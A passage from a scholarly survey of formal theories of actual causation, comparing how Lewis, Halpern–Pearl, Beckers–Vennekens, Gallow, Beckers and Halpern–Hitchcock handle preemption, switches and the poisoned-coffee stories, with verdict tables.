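Bullet is inessential, and deleting it gives Victim = Trainee or Supervisor, as in the original model. Deleting Supervisor instead gives Victim = Bullet or not Trainee. One can't delete both, because Victim would then always be 1. The table shows whether Trainee's shot is a cause of Victim's death under each definition.

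| Variables in the model | Lewis's chains (1973) | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Counterfactual NESS | Beckers–Vennekens, 2017 | Model-invariant theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, Bullet, Supervisor, Victim | cause | cause | cause | not a cause | cause |
| Trainee, Supervisor, Victim | not a cause | cause | cause | not a cause | cause |
| Trainee, Bullet, Victim | cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | cause |

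Lewis's chains give the right verdict only if the model includes Bullet, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition only if it includes Supervisor. In the last model, not shooting leads directly to the death, so its route counts as part of the route through Bullet. The Counterfactual NESS definition therefore fails too, and Beckers's preferred definition fails for much the same reason. The Beckers–Vennekens definition gives the same answer in all of these models, but nearly everyone thinks that answer is wrong, so stability alone is not enough.

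One could object that the equation Victim = Bullet or not Trainee is strange because it leaves out the person who would have fired the second shot. Gallow's draft compares such omissions to a model of a light switch that leaves out the current in the wire.

### Passing on a deviation

Gallow's theory also needs Hall's distinction between default states, which continue if nothing disturbs them, and departures from them, which Gallow calls *deviant*. The equations don't contain this information. If Clear is 1 when no boulder is rolling toward the hiker, then Survival = Duck or Clear, Duck = Boulder, and Clear = not Boulder. Apart from the variable names, these are the same equations as in the assassins case, yet the trainee's shot caused the death and the boulder did not cause the survival.

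In the published version, as Andreas and Günther set it out, a cause leads to its effect through a network of variables. Each variable in the network is paired with a contrast value, and the network must meet these conditions:

1. Each variable after the first depends on its parents in the network. If one looks only at that variable's equation, keeps its other parents at their actual values and switches its parents in the network to their contrasts, the variable switches to its contrast too.
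2. If another route leaves the network at one variable and rejoins it at another, both of those variables have values more deviant than their contrasts.
3. The same is true of the cause and the effect.
4. No smaller network meets the first two conditions.

In the assassins example, the network is Trainee, Bullet, Victim, and every contrast is 0. Setting Trainee to 0 in Bullet's equation makes Bullet 0. Setting Bullet to 0 in Victim's equation, with Supervisor still at 0, makes Victim 0. Supervisor provides another route from Trainee to Victim, but shooting and dying are both deviant, so the second condition holds and the shot is a cause of the death.

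Deleting Bullet makes Trainee a parent of Victim, and the death depends on the shot when Supervisor is held at 0. If Supervisor is deleted instead, Victim's equation becomes "Bullet or not Trainee". Trainee is held at 1 while this equation is tested, so setting Bullet to 0 again makes Victim 0. The boulder fails the third condition because survival is the default.

The theory also lets several events start a network together. When two rocks hit at once, neither throw meets the first condition alone, but the pair does, and each throw then counts as a cause.

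### Objections and a retraction

Andreas and Günther think this is perhaps the most elaborate theory of its kind, but find that it has trouble with switches. If flipping the railway switch is more deviant than leaving it alone, the theory counts the flip as a cause of the train's arrival. If it isn't, the theory doesn't even count the flip as a cause of the train taking the left-hand track. In their other example, Paula usually drives through a tunnel, but today it is closed, so she takes the mountain pass. The closure is deviant, so the theory counts it as a cause of her crossing the mountains, although it only changed her route.

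They also object that, on Gallow's theory, nobody can cause a default state, so stopping a neuron from firing would not cause it to stay silent. Gallow offers a variant that drops the third condition, but Andreas and Günther reply that it no longer fits the idea behind the theory, that a cause passes its deviance on to its effect. Gallow also admits that the account of defaults is incomplete. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, raises the more general worry that people who think causation is a fact about the world have reason to resist a normative element in it.

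Gallow raised the most damaging objection in the later paper on tracing causal processes. Fozzie and Harry each have a switch that points left or right, and a million dollars will burn unless the switches match. They start out mismatched. Fozzie wants the money, so he flips his switch. Harry wants to see it burn, so he flips his too, and the money burns. If each man's variable is 1 when he flips his switch, then Harry = Fozzie, and Burns is 1 if Fozzie and Harry have the same value. Fozzie's flip doesn't seem to have caused the fire, but the 2021 theory counts it as a cause, because Harry's flip depends on it and the fire depends on Harry's flip when Fozzie's is held fixed.

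In a second story, Kermit and Miss Piggy can each arm a bomb, and the money burns if exactly one bomb is armed. Kermit arms his. Miss Piggy would have armed hers if he hadn't, so she does nothing, and the money burns. Kermit plainly caused this. But the variable for Miss Piggy's bomb is inessential, and deleting it leaves the same equations, values and defaults as in the first story. A model-invariant theory must therefore treat Fozzie and Kermit alike.

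Gallow considers whether the players' intentions mislead us, since Kermit wanted the fire and Fozzie did not. Changing the intentions doesn't change our two judgements about the stories, so Gallow rejects the principle about models as "too strong".

Gallow's new theory traces consequences forward from a cause. The trace must include every deviant consequence but may leave out default ones. Miss Piggy's bomb being unarmed is a default, so one can ignore it and trace a process from Kermit's action to the fire. Harry's flip is deviant, so it must be included, and the money would still have burned if neither Fozzie nor Harry had flipped. The theory keeps a weaker kind of stability, since adding a variable between two others can reveal new causes but never removes old ones. Gallow also proves that the theory satisfies a general form of Sartorio's principle, from which Beckers and Vennekens took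 Asymmetry.

### Judging a model by principles

Beckers and Vennekens deal with the choice of model differently. They claim that someone who accepts their principles can judge a model regardless of the story it was meant to capture. A critic who thinks that BS = ST or BT gives the wrong answer about late preemption should therefore object to the model, which leaves out whose rock arrived first, rather than to the definition.

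This does separate the question of what caused what according to a model from the question of whether the model fits the story. McDonald makes the same distinction and observes that most of the literature has concentrated on the first question. But in practice people use verdicts to choose their models. Beckers and Vennekens themselves rejected Halpern and Pearl's equation for Billy's rock, and added each child's accuracy to the model of early preemption, partly because the alternatives had consequences that are hard to accept. Intuitions about the story therefore still affect the verdicts through the choice of variables, although the principles were supposed to make intuitions less important.

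The principles also apply to one model at a time, so they can't resolve a conflict between two. Take the train again, with variables for whether each track is clear:

Arrives = (Switch and LeftClear) or (not Switch and RightClear)

With all four variables equal to 1, the clear right-hand track is a NESS cause of the arrival, as before, even though the train doesn't use it. If that track had been blocked, it would not have contributed to the arrival, so the 2017 Beckers–Vennekens definition counts the clear track as a cause. If we take the switch's position as given and delete its variable, as Gallow's rule permits, the equation becomes Arrives = LeftClear, and the right-hand track is no longer a cause. The definition satisfies Dependence, Contributing and Asymmetry in both models. Someone who accepts all three principles must therefore still decide whether the switch belongs in the model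 before they can say whether the unused track helped the train to arrive.

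## Deriving the definition from what causal claims are for

Principles such as Dependence and Asymmetry restrict a definition's verdicts within a model, but they don't explain why anyone should want a relation that obeys them. Preemption makes this question hard to avoid. The bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so a definition that counts her throw as a cause has to rely on what would have happened without it if Billy were ignored. In his 2017 chapter *Actual Causation: What's the Use?*, Hitchcock asked what anyone gains from knowing what would have happened in that case.

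### Planning with several steps

Hitchcock starts from the idea that causes are handles people can use to get what they want. In the example described in Shimizu's Japanese reading notes on the chapter, Suzy breaks a window with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Her throw affects the window by two routes, since it sends a rock at the glass and keeps Billy from throwing, and the two effects cancel out. Hitchcock's test for an active route isolates the effect of her rock by holding fixed that Billy doesn't throw. The window then survives if Suzy doesn't throw either. On this view, an actual cause has an effect along a particular route, even if it makes no difference overall.

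Suzy herself has no use for this knowledge. If she only wants the window broken and knows what Billy will do, she can see that it will break either way. Causal decision theory, which advises people to choose actions by what those actions would bring about, therefore doesn't need a theory of preemption. In the 3:16 AM interview *causation probability and philosophy*, Hitchcock points out that Lewis's own account of causal decision theory never uses Lewis's theory of causation.

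Someone who can take several steps needs different information. Suppose Chris wants to protect the window. Stopping Suzy alone won't protect it, because Billy will throw. But Chris may be able to stop Billy too. To find that plan, Chris has to know whether the window's breaking depends on Suzy's throw when Billy, the backup, doesn't throw.

Hitchcock's more realistic example is a city council that is considering making cyclists wear helmets. Helmets protect heads, but they may also cause accidents by blocking a rider's view or encouraging drivers to pass too close. Some people may give up cycling, which reduces head injuries in a way the council doesn't want. The overall effect of the law is hard to predict, but if the council knows what the law does along each causal route, it can counter the bad effects, for example by subsidising helmets or building cycle lanes. Hitchcock warns that knowing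 about one route helps only as part of a whole plan, because the law alone might increase head injuries. He offers all this to explain why people care about actual causation and does not claim to define it.

Woodward's 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face* applies the same kind of question to causal thinking in general. In the Brains Blog's *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, Woodward calls the approach "functional", meaning that it tries to understand causal reasoning through the human goals it serves, and contrasts it with asking what causation "is". The approach treats a causal concept as a kind of tool, so one can ask how well the concept works.

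Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, argues that Hitchcock's purpose doesn't explain the standard verdict on late preemption. When Suzy and Billy both throw, anyone who wants to save the bottle has to stop both of them, and the same would be true if Billy's rock were in front. A planner therefore has no reason to care which rock arrived first. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition seems to supply a reason, because the shattering depends on Suzy's throw once we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. Fischer replies that if somebody stops Suzy, Billy's rock will hit the intact bottle unless someone blocks the rock or takes the bottle away, which is what one would do about any rock that was going to hit.

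The difference between Suzy and Billy does matter to someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment for the harm they actually did, because only Suzy broke the bottle. Fischer concludes that different purposes favour different definitions, and had already argued for more than one concept in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (2021). An argument from purpose therefore needs a purpose for which the difference between the two throwers matters. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers looks for one in how people learn and share causal models, and credits Woodward's project as the inspiration.

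### Equations that permit several values

The definition depends on a more general kind of causal model, which Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, introduced for other reasons. Suppose a patient receives no treatment and doesn't recover, and the treatment works for some people and not for others. In an ordinary causal model, the background conditions have to settle whether she would have recovered with treatment. Beckers allows an equation to return a set of possible values, so that the model can leave this open:

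Recovers = 0 if Treated = 0  
Recovers is 0 or 1 if Treated = 1

Such a model drops only the assumption that one can always find variables whose values determine the outcome through a stable equation, and doesn't imply that the world is indeterministic.

Since a context no longer determines everything that happens, we also have to specify what did happen. Suppose the patient was treated and recovered. The equation allows that she might or might not have recovered in a different bed, but the treatment did work, and moving the bed gives no reason to think it would have failed. Beckers therefore changes the equations before evaluating any counterfactual. When a variable's parents take their actual values, its equation now returns only the value that actually occurred. Otherwise the equation is unchanged. In this example, Recovers becomes 1 if Treated = 1. Beckers calls the result the *actualized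 refinement* of the model. A deterministic model is its own actualized refinement.

The definition of counterfactual dependence stays the same, except that it now requires only that E *might* have been different if C had been. The untreated patient's failure to recover depends on her lack of treatment, because with treatment she might have recovered. In a deterministic model, "might" and "would" are equivalent.

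### What a single dependence reveals

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable whose equation mentions it, and C is an *ancestor* of E if a path of arrows leads from C to E. Beckers proves that if E ever depends on C, even only under interventions on other variables, then C is an ancestor of E.

To see why, suppose that E might have been different if C had been different. The refined equation for E returns E's actual value whenever E's parents keep their actual values, so at least one parent must have changed too. If that parent is C, there is an arrow from C to E. If not, that parent depends on C, and the same argument applies to it. The model has finitely many variables and no loops, so tracing back through parents in this way must eventually reach C.

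The proof relies on carrying over what actually happened into the counterfactual situation. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, object to frameworks that require the actual and counterfactual worlds to be as alike as possible, and propose one in which the two worlds can share any amount of information or none. If they shared none, the patient's recovery might have been different in a different bed for no reason, and we could not infer anything about the arrows from dependence.

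The converse of the theorem is false. Let X = A if Z = 1 and X = −A if Z = 0, and let Y be the absolute value of X. Z is an ancestor of Y, but changing Z never changes Y.

Someone who says that the bottle might not have broken without Suzy's throw thus also conveys that some causal path leads from her throw to the bottle. Beckers asks how much this adds to what experiments can show. He imagines an ideal learner who has tried every possible intervention in every context at least once. Suppose the bottle broke every time Suzy threw and never when she didn't. Two models fit:

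| Model | Ancestor pairs | Bottle after a throw | Bottle without a throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS = ST | one | breaks | survives |
| BS is 0 or 1 | none | may do either | may do either |

The model with no arrow treats the perfect match between throws and broken bottles as a coincidence. The learner could exclude it by assuming that whatever never happened is impossible, but one previously unseen result would refute that assumption. Beckers instead prefers simpler models, where a model can be simpler by permitting fewer outcomes or by having fewer ancestor pairs. He excludes a model only if another one that fits the data is simpler by one measure and at least as simple by the other. Here each model is simpler by one measure, so he keeps both. He regards the model that permits fewer outcomes as the more normal, and the others as less plausible the more arrows they lose.

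A single counterfactual can exclude the model with no arrow. BS has no parents in that model, so once the bottle has broken, the refined equation returns 1 whatever Suzy does. If the learner finds out that the bottle might have survived without her throw, there must be an arrow.

Sometimes only a counterfactual distinguishes two causal models. Suppose each of two treatments sometimes works and sometimes fails. A model with an arrow from the choice of treatment to recovery permits the same experimental results as a model without one. The models differ only in whether a patient who didn't recover might have recovered with the other treatment. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient on the same occasion, and Beckers doesn't explain how else anyone could find out. The theory makes better sense for communication, where a speaker who already knows the mechanism tells someone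 else part of it.

### Structural simplification

The models with fewer arrows are *structural simplifications*. To simplify a model relative to what actually happened, one removes some arrows under three conditions:

1. After an arrow from X to Y is gone, no other path leads from X to Y. Every removal therefore gets rid of an ancestor pair.
2. A variable that loses a parent gets a new equation, which returns every value that the old equation could have returned for any value of the lost parent.
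3. The actual values of the remaining parents still guarantee the variable's actual value.

The last condition follows from Beckers's requirement that refining the simplified model give a simplification of the refined original model, so he doesn't state it separately. When the remaining parents have their actual values, the refined simplified equation returns only the value that occurred. The second condition requires it to return every value the original equation could have returned for some value of the lost parent. So with the remaining parents at their actual values, the original equation must return the value that occurred, whatever the value of the lost parent.

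Beckers proves that among all models with the reduced set of arrows, the simplified one adds as few new possibilities as it can. The definition of actual causation follows in one line:

**C = c is an actual cause of E = e if E = e counterfactually depends on C = c in some structural simplification of the model, given what actually happened.**

Removing no arrows also counts as a simplification, so dependence in the original model is sufficient for causation. Since simplifying never adds an arrow, a cause must be an ancestor of its effect.

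### The two rocks once more

In late preemption, Beckers uses Halpern and Pearl's equations:

BS = SH or BH  
SH = ST  
BH = BT and not SH

Both children throw, and Suzy's rock hits first, so ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. The table shows the effect of removing each of the model's five arrows on its own.

| Arrow | Remaining parent | Values the child could then have | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|
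| ST to SH | none | 0 or 1 | no |
| SH to BH | BT = 1 | 0 or 1 | no |
| BT to BH | SH = 1 | 0 | yes |
| SH to BS | BH = 0 | 0 or 1 | no |
| BH to BS | SH = 1 | 1 | yes |

Suzy's hit guarantees that the bottle breaks, whatever Billy's rock does, so the arrow from BH to BS can go. BS then has only SH as a parent. If SH = 1, the old equation returned 1 for either value of BH. If SH = 0, it returned 0 or 1, depending on BH. The simplified equation is:

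BS = 1 if SH = 1  
BS is 0 or 1 if SH = 0

If we set ST to 0, so that Suzy doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit (SH = 0) and Billy's does (BH = 1). But BS, which represents whether the bottle shatters, no longer has BH as a parent, and it may be 0 or 1. The bottle might not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

As before, the shattering doesn't depend on Billy's throw in the original model. The only other simplifications remove the arrow from BT to BH, the arrow from BH to BS, or both, and each cuts the only path from Billy's throw to the bottle. By the theorem about ancestors, the shattering can't depend on his throw in any of these simplifications, so his throw is not a cause.

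This makes precise what it means to ignore the backup. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition keeps BH at 0, against the equation for BH. In the simplified model Billy's rock does hit, and the bottle may survive, which the original equation for BS rules out. Both approaches consider something that couldn't happen according to the original model. Beckers can at least explain why someone might consider it, which is that a learner might be unsure of the model.

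Beckers thinks the result vindicates the simple theory that actual causation is counterfactual dependence, though he concedes that this requires "a very broad interpretation of possibility".

### Whether the purpose fixes the definition

After all the experiments, the learner's weakest hypothesis is that the true model is some structural simplification of the most normal one. Beckers proposes that a causal claim is the weakest statement about how the effect depends on the cause in the actual situation that could refute this hypothesis. If the effect depends on the cause in some simplification of the true model, then the cause is an ancestor of the effect in the true model. So if the learner's most normal model has no path between them, the hypothesis is wrong.

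But the weaker statement "Billy's throw is an ancestor of the shattering" would refute the same hypothesis, and so would "if Suzy hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw". Either would help a learner who hadn't realised that Billy's rocks can break bottles. Beckers excludes such statements by requiring dependence in the *actual* situation. That requirement is reasonable for anyone who already thinks of actual causation as a relation between the events of one occasion, but it doesn't follow from what a learner needs. Fischer's difficulty therefore applies here too, because learning gives no more reason than planning does to mention Suzy's throw and leave out Billy's.

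The choice of simplicity measure matters too. Beckers acknowledges that there are many ways to measure a graph's complexity, and suggests counting ancestor pairs because of the theorem that dependence reveals ancestors. But he also proves that there is an arrow from X to Y exactly when Y depends on X with every other variable held fixed. By the same reasoning, one could count arrows instead, which would mean dropping the first condition on simplifications.

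The two measures give the same result for late preemption but different results when only Billy throws. In that case, ST = 0, BT = 1, SH = 0, BH = 1 and BS = 1. Billy's hit guarantees the shattering whatever the value of SH, so the arrow from SH to BS meets the third condition, but it fails the first because a path from SH to BS remains through BH. No other arrow can be removed either, so the only simplification of the model is the model itself. In it, the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so her not throwing is not a cause.

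If one counts arrows instead, removing the arrow from SH to BS simplifies the model, and BS is then 1 if BH = 1 and can be either 0 or 1 otherwise. If ST is set to 1, Suzy's rock hits, so Billy's doesn't, BH is 0, and the bottle might survive. Suzy's *not throwing* would then be a cause of the shattering. Nearly everyone would reject this, but the account of learning doesn't explain why a learner should count ancestor pairs rather than arrows.

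The learner had reason to consider simplifications because she might be wrong about the details of the model, but some people have no such doubts. Suppose investigators establish beyond doubt that Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. They would still say that Suzy broke it. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, adds that his earlier account of counterfactuals was meant only for realistic models that are causally complete, which means roughly that they leave out no relevant cause. For a learner, a simplified model may be the true and complete one, but the investigators know that it leaves something out.

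A defender could reply that a concept serves a whole community of learners, and that its meaning doesn't change whenever one speaker becomes certain. This reply is fair and fits Woodward's approach. It also turns the argument into a hypothesis about why people have the concept. Researchers could test that hypothesis by studying what listeners infer from causal claims, but Beckers doesn't offer such evidence.

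### Earlier verdicts and other purposes

Beckers presents the 2025 definition as based entirely on its function, not on intuitions about examples. He still thinks it must give defensible verdicts on the examples in the literature, since otherwise it would define a different concept, even if an interesting one. He refers readers to his 2021 paper instead of going through the examples again, because the new definition agrees with the one he preferred there on every example that paper discusses. He describes one other case where the two definitions disagree, which includes a variable for Suzy's aim, and considers the new verdict an improvement.

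The verdicts serve both as a test that the definition has to pass and as a reason to prefer it to its predecessor. Their agreement with the definition may partly reflect a well-informed choice of measure, because counting arrows would have failed on a story that Beckers had already used, in another version, against his own earlier definition. He had also chosen the 2021 definition by comparing verdicts on Halpern and Pearl's examples. The agreement would be more striking if thinking about learning had led to the definition without any help from examples.

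In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026), Beckers again argues against relying on verdicts, this time targeting Andreas and Günther, who have proposed seven definitions of actual causation over a series of papers. According to Beckers, their early papers distinguished preemption from switches by structure alone, while later ones relied on which events are deviant. Beckers tests the later view with a sequel to the assassin story, in which a trainee surgeon saves Victim while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The structure is the same, but the backup would now be following a moral norm instead of violating one, and the later definitions imply that the trainee didn't cause Victim's survival. Beckers concludes that intuitions can't serve as fixed data when their own defenders have revised them, and cites the 2025 paper as an example of a more systematic foundation.

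Beckers also proves there that Andreas and Günther's latest definition gives the same verdicts in every model as one of their regularity definitions, and as a third definition based on what would have happened without the cause. Three different ideas about what causation is thus lead to the same verdicts, which makes it harder to argue from a rationale to a single definition, including his own. He grants that definitions with identical verdicts may still differ in what they treat as basic, but says that Andreas and Günther haven't explained why this should matter. The 2025 paper does better here, since it at least specifies what causal claims are supposed to do.

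A different purpose can also lead to a different kind of concept. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, want to explain the outputs of large statistical models. In their example, a bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Being a man wouldn't have helped her, since the bank would then have found her bad credit. Better credit wouldn't have helped either, since the bank rejects all women. The paper follows Halpern in holding fixed that she didn't fail a credit check, which makes her gender the cause.

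Halpern asks whether at least one choice of variables to hold fixed reveals the dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over the choices to give each candidate a score, which they can estimate by sampling when a model is too large for an exhaustive search. In their example, one dropped match lands by a petrol pump, while another sets fire to a squirrel's tail two hundred feet away, and the squirrel runs to the petrol station. Halpern's definition counts dropping the match as a cause of the fire in both cases, but the score can be lower in the squirrel case. They prove that, under certain conditions, a score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. Their purpose therefore leads them to add degrees to Halpern's definition without changing which candidates count as causes.

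Other researchers have paid more attention to the models than to the argument about learning. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* mentions the 2025 paper only as an extension to nondeterministic settings, and adopts the modified Halpern–Pearl definition because it is clear and takes less computation to check. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) had already argued that it is unclear how Beckers's nondeterministic models could represent various features of actions that unfold over time. It instead defines actual causes in the nondeterministic situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about sequences of actions.

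## The same cases under each definition

Authors model the same story with different equations, so the verdicts of these definitions can be compared fairly only when the definitions are applied to the same equations. Beckers and Vennekens count Suzy's throw as a cause in early preemption only after adding a variable for Billy's accuracy. Halpern and Pearl reject the railway switch as a cause only if one variable stands for both tracks.

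### Two stories about coffee

Four of the six stories are symmetric overdetermination, early preemption, late preemption and the switch. The other two, which Brad Weslake named, share an equation for Victim's death:

Dies = Poison and not Antidote

In **Careful Antidote**, described earlier, Bodyguard adds an antidote although Assassin has decided not to poison Victim's coffee. Poison is 0, Antidote is 1, and Victim survives.

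In **Careful Poisoning**, Assistant puts a harmless antidote in the coffee. Buddy then adds a poison that is normally lethal, and the antidote neutralises it. Buddy would not have added the poison if Assistant had not added the antidote, so there is a second equation:

Poison = Antidote

Beckers and Vennekens quote a motive that Hitchcock supplied. Assistant is up for a promotion and wants to appear to have foiled an assassination, and Buddy is helping.

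Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, report that in both stories most people deny that the antidote caused Victim to survive, though people are far from unanimous about the story with the conspirators. Neither they nor Beckers and Vennekens cite an experiment on either story.

### Thirty-five verdicts

The table uses the three-variable model of the assassins, the model of the train with a variable for each track, and Halpern and Pearl's equations for late preemption. Beckers and Vennekens reject Halpern and Pearl's equations, so their column uses their own model, in which both rocks arrive but Billy's arrives too late. Every backup is perfectly reliable. In Careful Antidote, Assassin backs out before Bodyguard acts.

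| Story | Candidate cause | Common verdict | Dependence | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Beckers–Vennekens with timing | Counterfactual NESS | Structural simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric overdetermination | either throw | cause | no | part of a cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Early preemption | Trainee's shot | cause | no | cause | no | cause | cause |
| Late preemption | Suzy's throw | cause | no | cause | cause | cause | cause |
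| Late preemption | Billy's throw | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Switch | flipping the switch | no | no | cause | no | cause | cause |
| Careful Poisoning | the antidote | no | no | cause | no | cause | cause |
| Careful Antidote | the antidote | no | no | part of a cause | no | cause | cause |

Dependence counts none of the candidates as causes, because in all these stories the effect would have happened anyway. The Beckers–Vennekens definition departs from the common verdict only in the case where people are surest, since hardly anyone doubts that Trainee killed Victim. Beckers's two later definitions agree in every row, counting everything as a cause except Billy's late throw.

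Under the **modified Halpern–Pearl** definition, as before, holding Supervisor, BH or RT at its actual value of 0 reveals the dependence in early preemption, late preemption and the switch, respectively. In Careful Poisoning, if Poison is held at 1, Victim dies without the antidote. In Careful Antidote, as with two simultaneous throws, holding a variable fixed doesn't reveal a dependence, so the antidote is only part of a cause.

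Under the **Beckers–Vennekens** definition, a producer of the effect is not a cause if its absence would also have produced the effect. This excludes Trainee's shot, the flip, and the antidote in Careful Poisoning. Without that antidote, Buddy would have added no poison, which would have guaranteed Victim's survival. Beckers and Vennekens therefore call the story "nothing but a switch". They exclude the antidote in Careful Antidote because it came too late.

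**Counterfactual NESS and structural simplification.** For each of the six candidates that these definitions accept, the table shows the route from the candidate to the effect, the route from its absence to the same effect, and the arrow removed to simplify the model.

| Candidate | Its route to the effect | Route from its absence | Arrow to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, overdetermination | direct | none | BT to BS |
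| Trainee's shot | direct | Supervisor | Supervisor to Victim |
| Suzy's throw, late preemption | SH | SH, BH | BH to BS |
| Flipping the switch | LT | RT | RT to Dest |
| Antidote, Careful Poisoning | direct | Poison | Poison to Dies |
| Antidote, Careful Antidote | direct | none | Poison to Dies |

The route from the absence is never part of the candidate's own route, so all six pass Beckers's Counterfactual NESS test.

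Structural simplification takes one more step, which is easiest to see in Careful Poisoning. With the antidote in the coffee, Victim survives whether or not there is poison, and Poison affects Dies by no other path, so one may remove the arrow between them. The equation becomes:

Dies = 0 if Antidote = 1  
Dies is 0 or 1 if Antidote = 0

Without the antidote Victim might now die, so the antidote is a cause. But Buddy would still have left the poison out, so this verdict relies on a possibility in which Victim dies after drinking harmless coffee. Beckers allows such possibilities because a learner may be unsure which arrows are real, but it is hard to imagine a learner being unsure whether poison affects Victim's survival.

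### Shooting, not shooting and Asymmetry

The table confirms a pattern. The Beckers–Vennekens definition rejects both the flip and the shot, and the later definitions accept both. Some of this depends on the variables. Besides the three-variable model, one can add a variable for Trainee's bullet, or use a single variable for whose bullet is in the air (Trainee's, Supervisor's or nobody's). The modified Halpern–Pearl definition, Counterfactual NESS and structural simplification all give the same answers:

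| Variables between Trainee and Victim | If Trainee shoots, is the shot a cause? | If Trainee holds fire, is holding fire a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | yes | no |
| Bullet, Supervisor | yes | yes |
| whose bullet is in the air | no | no |

The train case has three corresponding models, with a variable for the right-hand track only, one for each track, or one for which track the train takes. Authors who count the shot as a cause but not the flip usually combine the top row for the assassins with the bottom row for the train. That may be reasonable, but the difference between the verdicts then comes from the choice of variables, not the definition. If they modelled the assassins in the way that gives the right answer about the train, Trainee's shot would not count as a cause of Victim's death.

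The middle row violates Asymmetry, and no definition that uses only equations and values can avoid the problem. In the model with Bullet and Supervisor, the equations stay the same if we swap the two variables and swap shooting with not shooting. A definition whose verdicts don't depend on which value is labeled 1 must therefore count both the shot and the failure to shoot as causes, or neither. Asymmetry rules out counting both. So anyone who keeps the principle must either deny that Trainee killed Victim in this model or add information that the equations lack.

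Beckers doesn't list Asymmetry among the assumptions that the Counterfactual NESS definition satisfies. He replaces it with the weaker idea that a cause has to make a difference to the *manner* in which the effect came about. Trainee's shot does, since Victim would otherwise have died from Supervisor's bullet. But flipping the switch also makes a difference to the manner of the train's arrival. Sartorio dismissed the flip because it affects only the train's route, so the weaker idea gives up the judgement that motivated Asymmetry.

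### The isomorphism problem

Two rows of the verdict table match two others for a deeper reason. Let Survives be 1 when Victim lives, and let Clean be 1 when there is no poison in the coffee. Careful Antidote then has one equation, with both variables on the right equal to 1:

Survives = Clean or Antidote

This is the equation for two simultaneous rocks, BS = ST or BT. In Careful Poisoning there is a second equation:

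Clean = not Antidote

These are the equations for the assassins, with the antidote in place of Trainee's shot and clean coffee in place of Supervisor's shot, and the variables take the same values. But people call Trainee's shot a cause and don't call the antidote in Careful Poisoning one. They also call each simultaneous throw a cause, but not the antidote in Careful Antidote.

Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. Any definition whose only inputs are equations and values must disagree with the common verdict on at least one story in each pair. The Beckers–Vennekens definition avoids this in the first pair only because it also takes timing as an input.

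They also raise a problem of disagreement. A neighbour fails to water some flowers in hot weather, and the flowers die. Everyone accepts the same equation, in which the flowers die if it is hot and nobody waters them. But some philosophers deny that omissions are ever causes, some accept them all, some give them secondary status, and some accept only those that break a norm. No single verdict computed from the equation could agree with all four views.

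### Defaults and normality

One response is to add information about what is normal. Hall distinguishes default states from departures from them, and in 2007 Hitchcock applied a similar idea to prevention, omission, preemption and overdetermination. According to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, both theories rely on an implicit understanding of normality and add no formal machinery for it.

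Halpern and Hitchcock make normality explicit by adding to the causal model an ordering of possible worlds by how normal they are. A possible world is an assignment of values to the endogenous variables, and some pairs of worlds may be incomparable. They start from the updated Halpern–Pearl definition, under which showing that something is a cause requires finding an altered world where the candidate and the effect are both absent. They call this world a witness, and require it to be at least as normal as the actual world.

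The requirement separates the first pair of stories:

- **Two simultaneous rocks.** The witness for Suzy's throw is a world where nobody throws and the bottle survives. Throwing rocks at bottles is less typical than not throwing them, so the witness is more normal than the actual world and her throw is a cause.
- **Careful Antidote.** In the witness, somebody poisons the coffee, nobody adds an antidote, and Victim dies. In the actual world there is an antidote and no poison. Each world contains one untypical act, and neither is more normal overall. Since they are incomparable, the antidote is not a cause.

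This result depends on the witness and the actual world being incomparable. An earlier paper by Halpern and Hitchcock, *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), gave worlds numerical ranks. In one of its rankings, a coffee with neither substance has rank 0, a coffee with one has rank 1, and a coffee with both has rank 2. The witness and the actual world would then have the same rank, which is enough for the antidote to count as a cause.

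Under the later ordering, Assassin's decision not to use the poison has the same witness as the antidote, so it is not a cause either, and nothing in the model caused Victim to survive. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive. A missing cause is easier to accept for Victim's survival than for a broken bottle, because people seldom ask why someone survived a cup of ordinary coffee.

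In the second pair, the witness for Trainee's shot is a world where neither assassin fires. That world violates the equation that makes Supervisor fire when Trainee doesn't, but it is still more normal than a world with a killing, so the shot is a cause. The witness for Careful Poisoning is a world with poison and no antidote. If we judge each variable separately, that world is more normal than the actual one, because it differs only in lacking an atypical antidote, so the antidote would be a cause.

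Halpern and Hitchcock call this a subtle mistake and say that one should also rank the ways Buddy's act could depend on Assistant's. Never adding poison is the most typical, adding it only after the antidote comes next, and adding it regardless is the least typical. The witness requires a Buddy who adds poison regardless, and so is willing to kill. The witness world is therefore incomparable to the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause.

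Both witnesses break an equation, but Halpern and Hitchcock treat one violation as normal and the other as abnormal. They have a good reason, because an assassin who holds back is behaving more normally than a bodyguard who poisons someone. But that reason is moral and statistical, and someone has to supply it anew for each story. Halpern and Hitchcock present their proposal as a flexible framework for representing different causal judgements. Because it can represent all four views about the neighbour and the flowers, matching the common verdict about the coffee gives it little support.

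Halpern raises a different worry in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), asking whether people would feel differently about the antidote if poisoning were common or accepted. If it were, the witness would be more normal and the antidote would count as a cause, even though nothing about this cup of coffee had changed.

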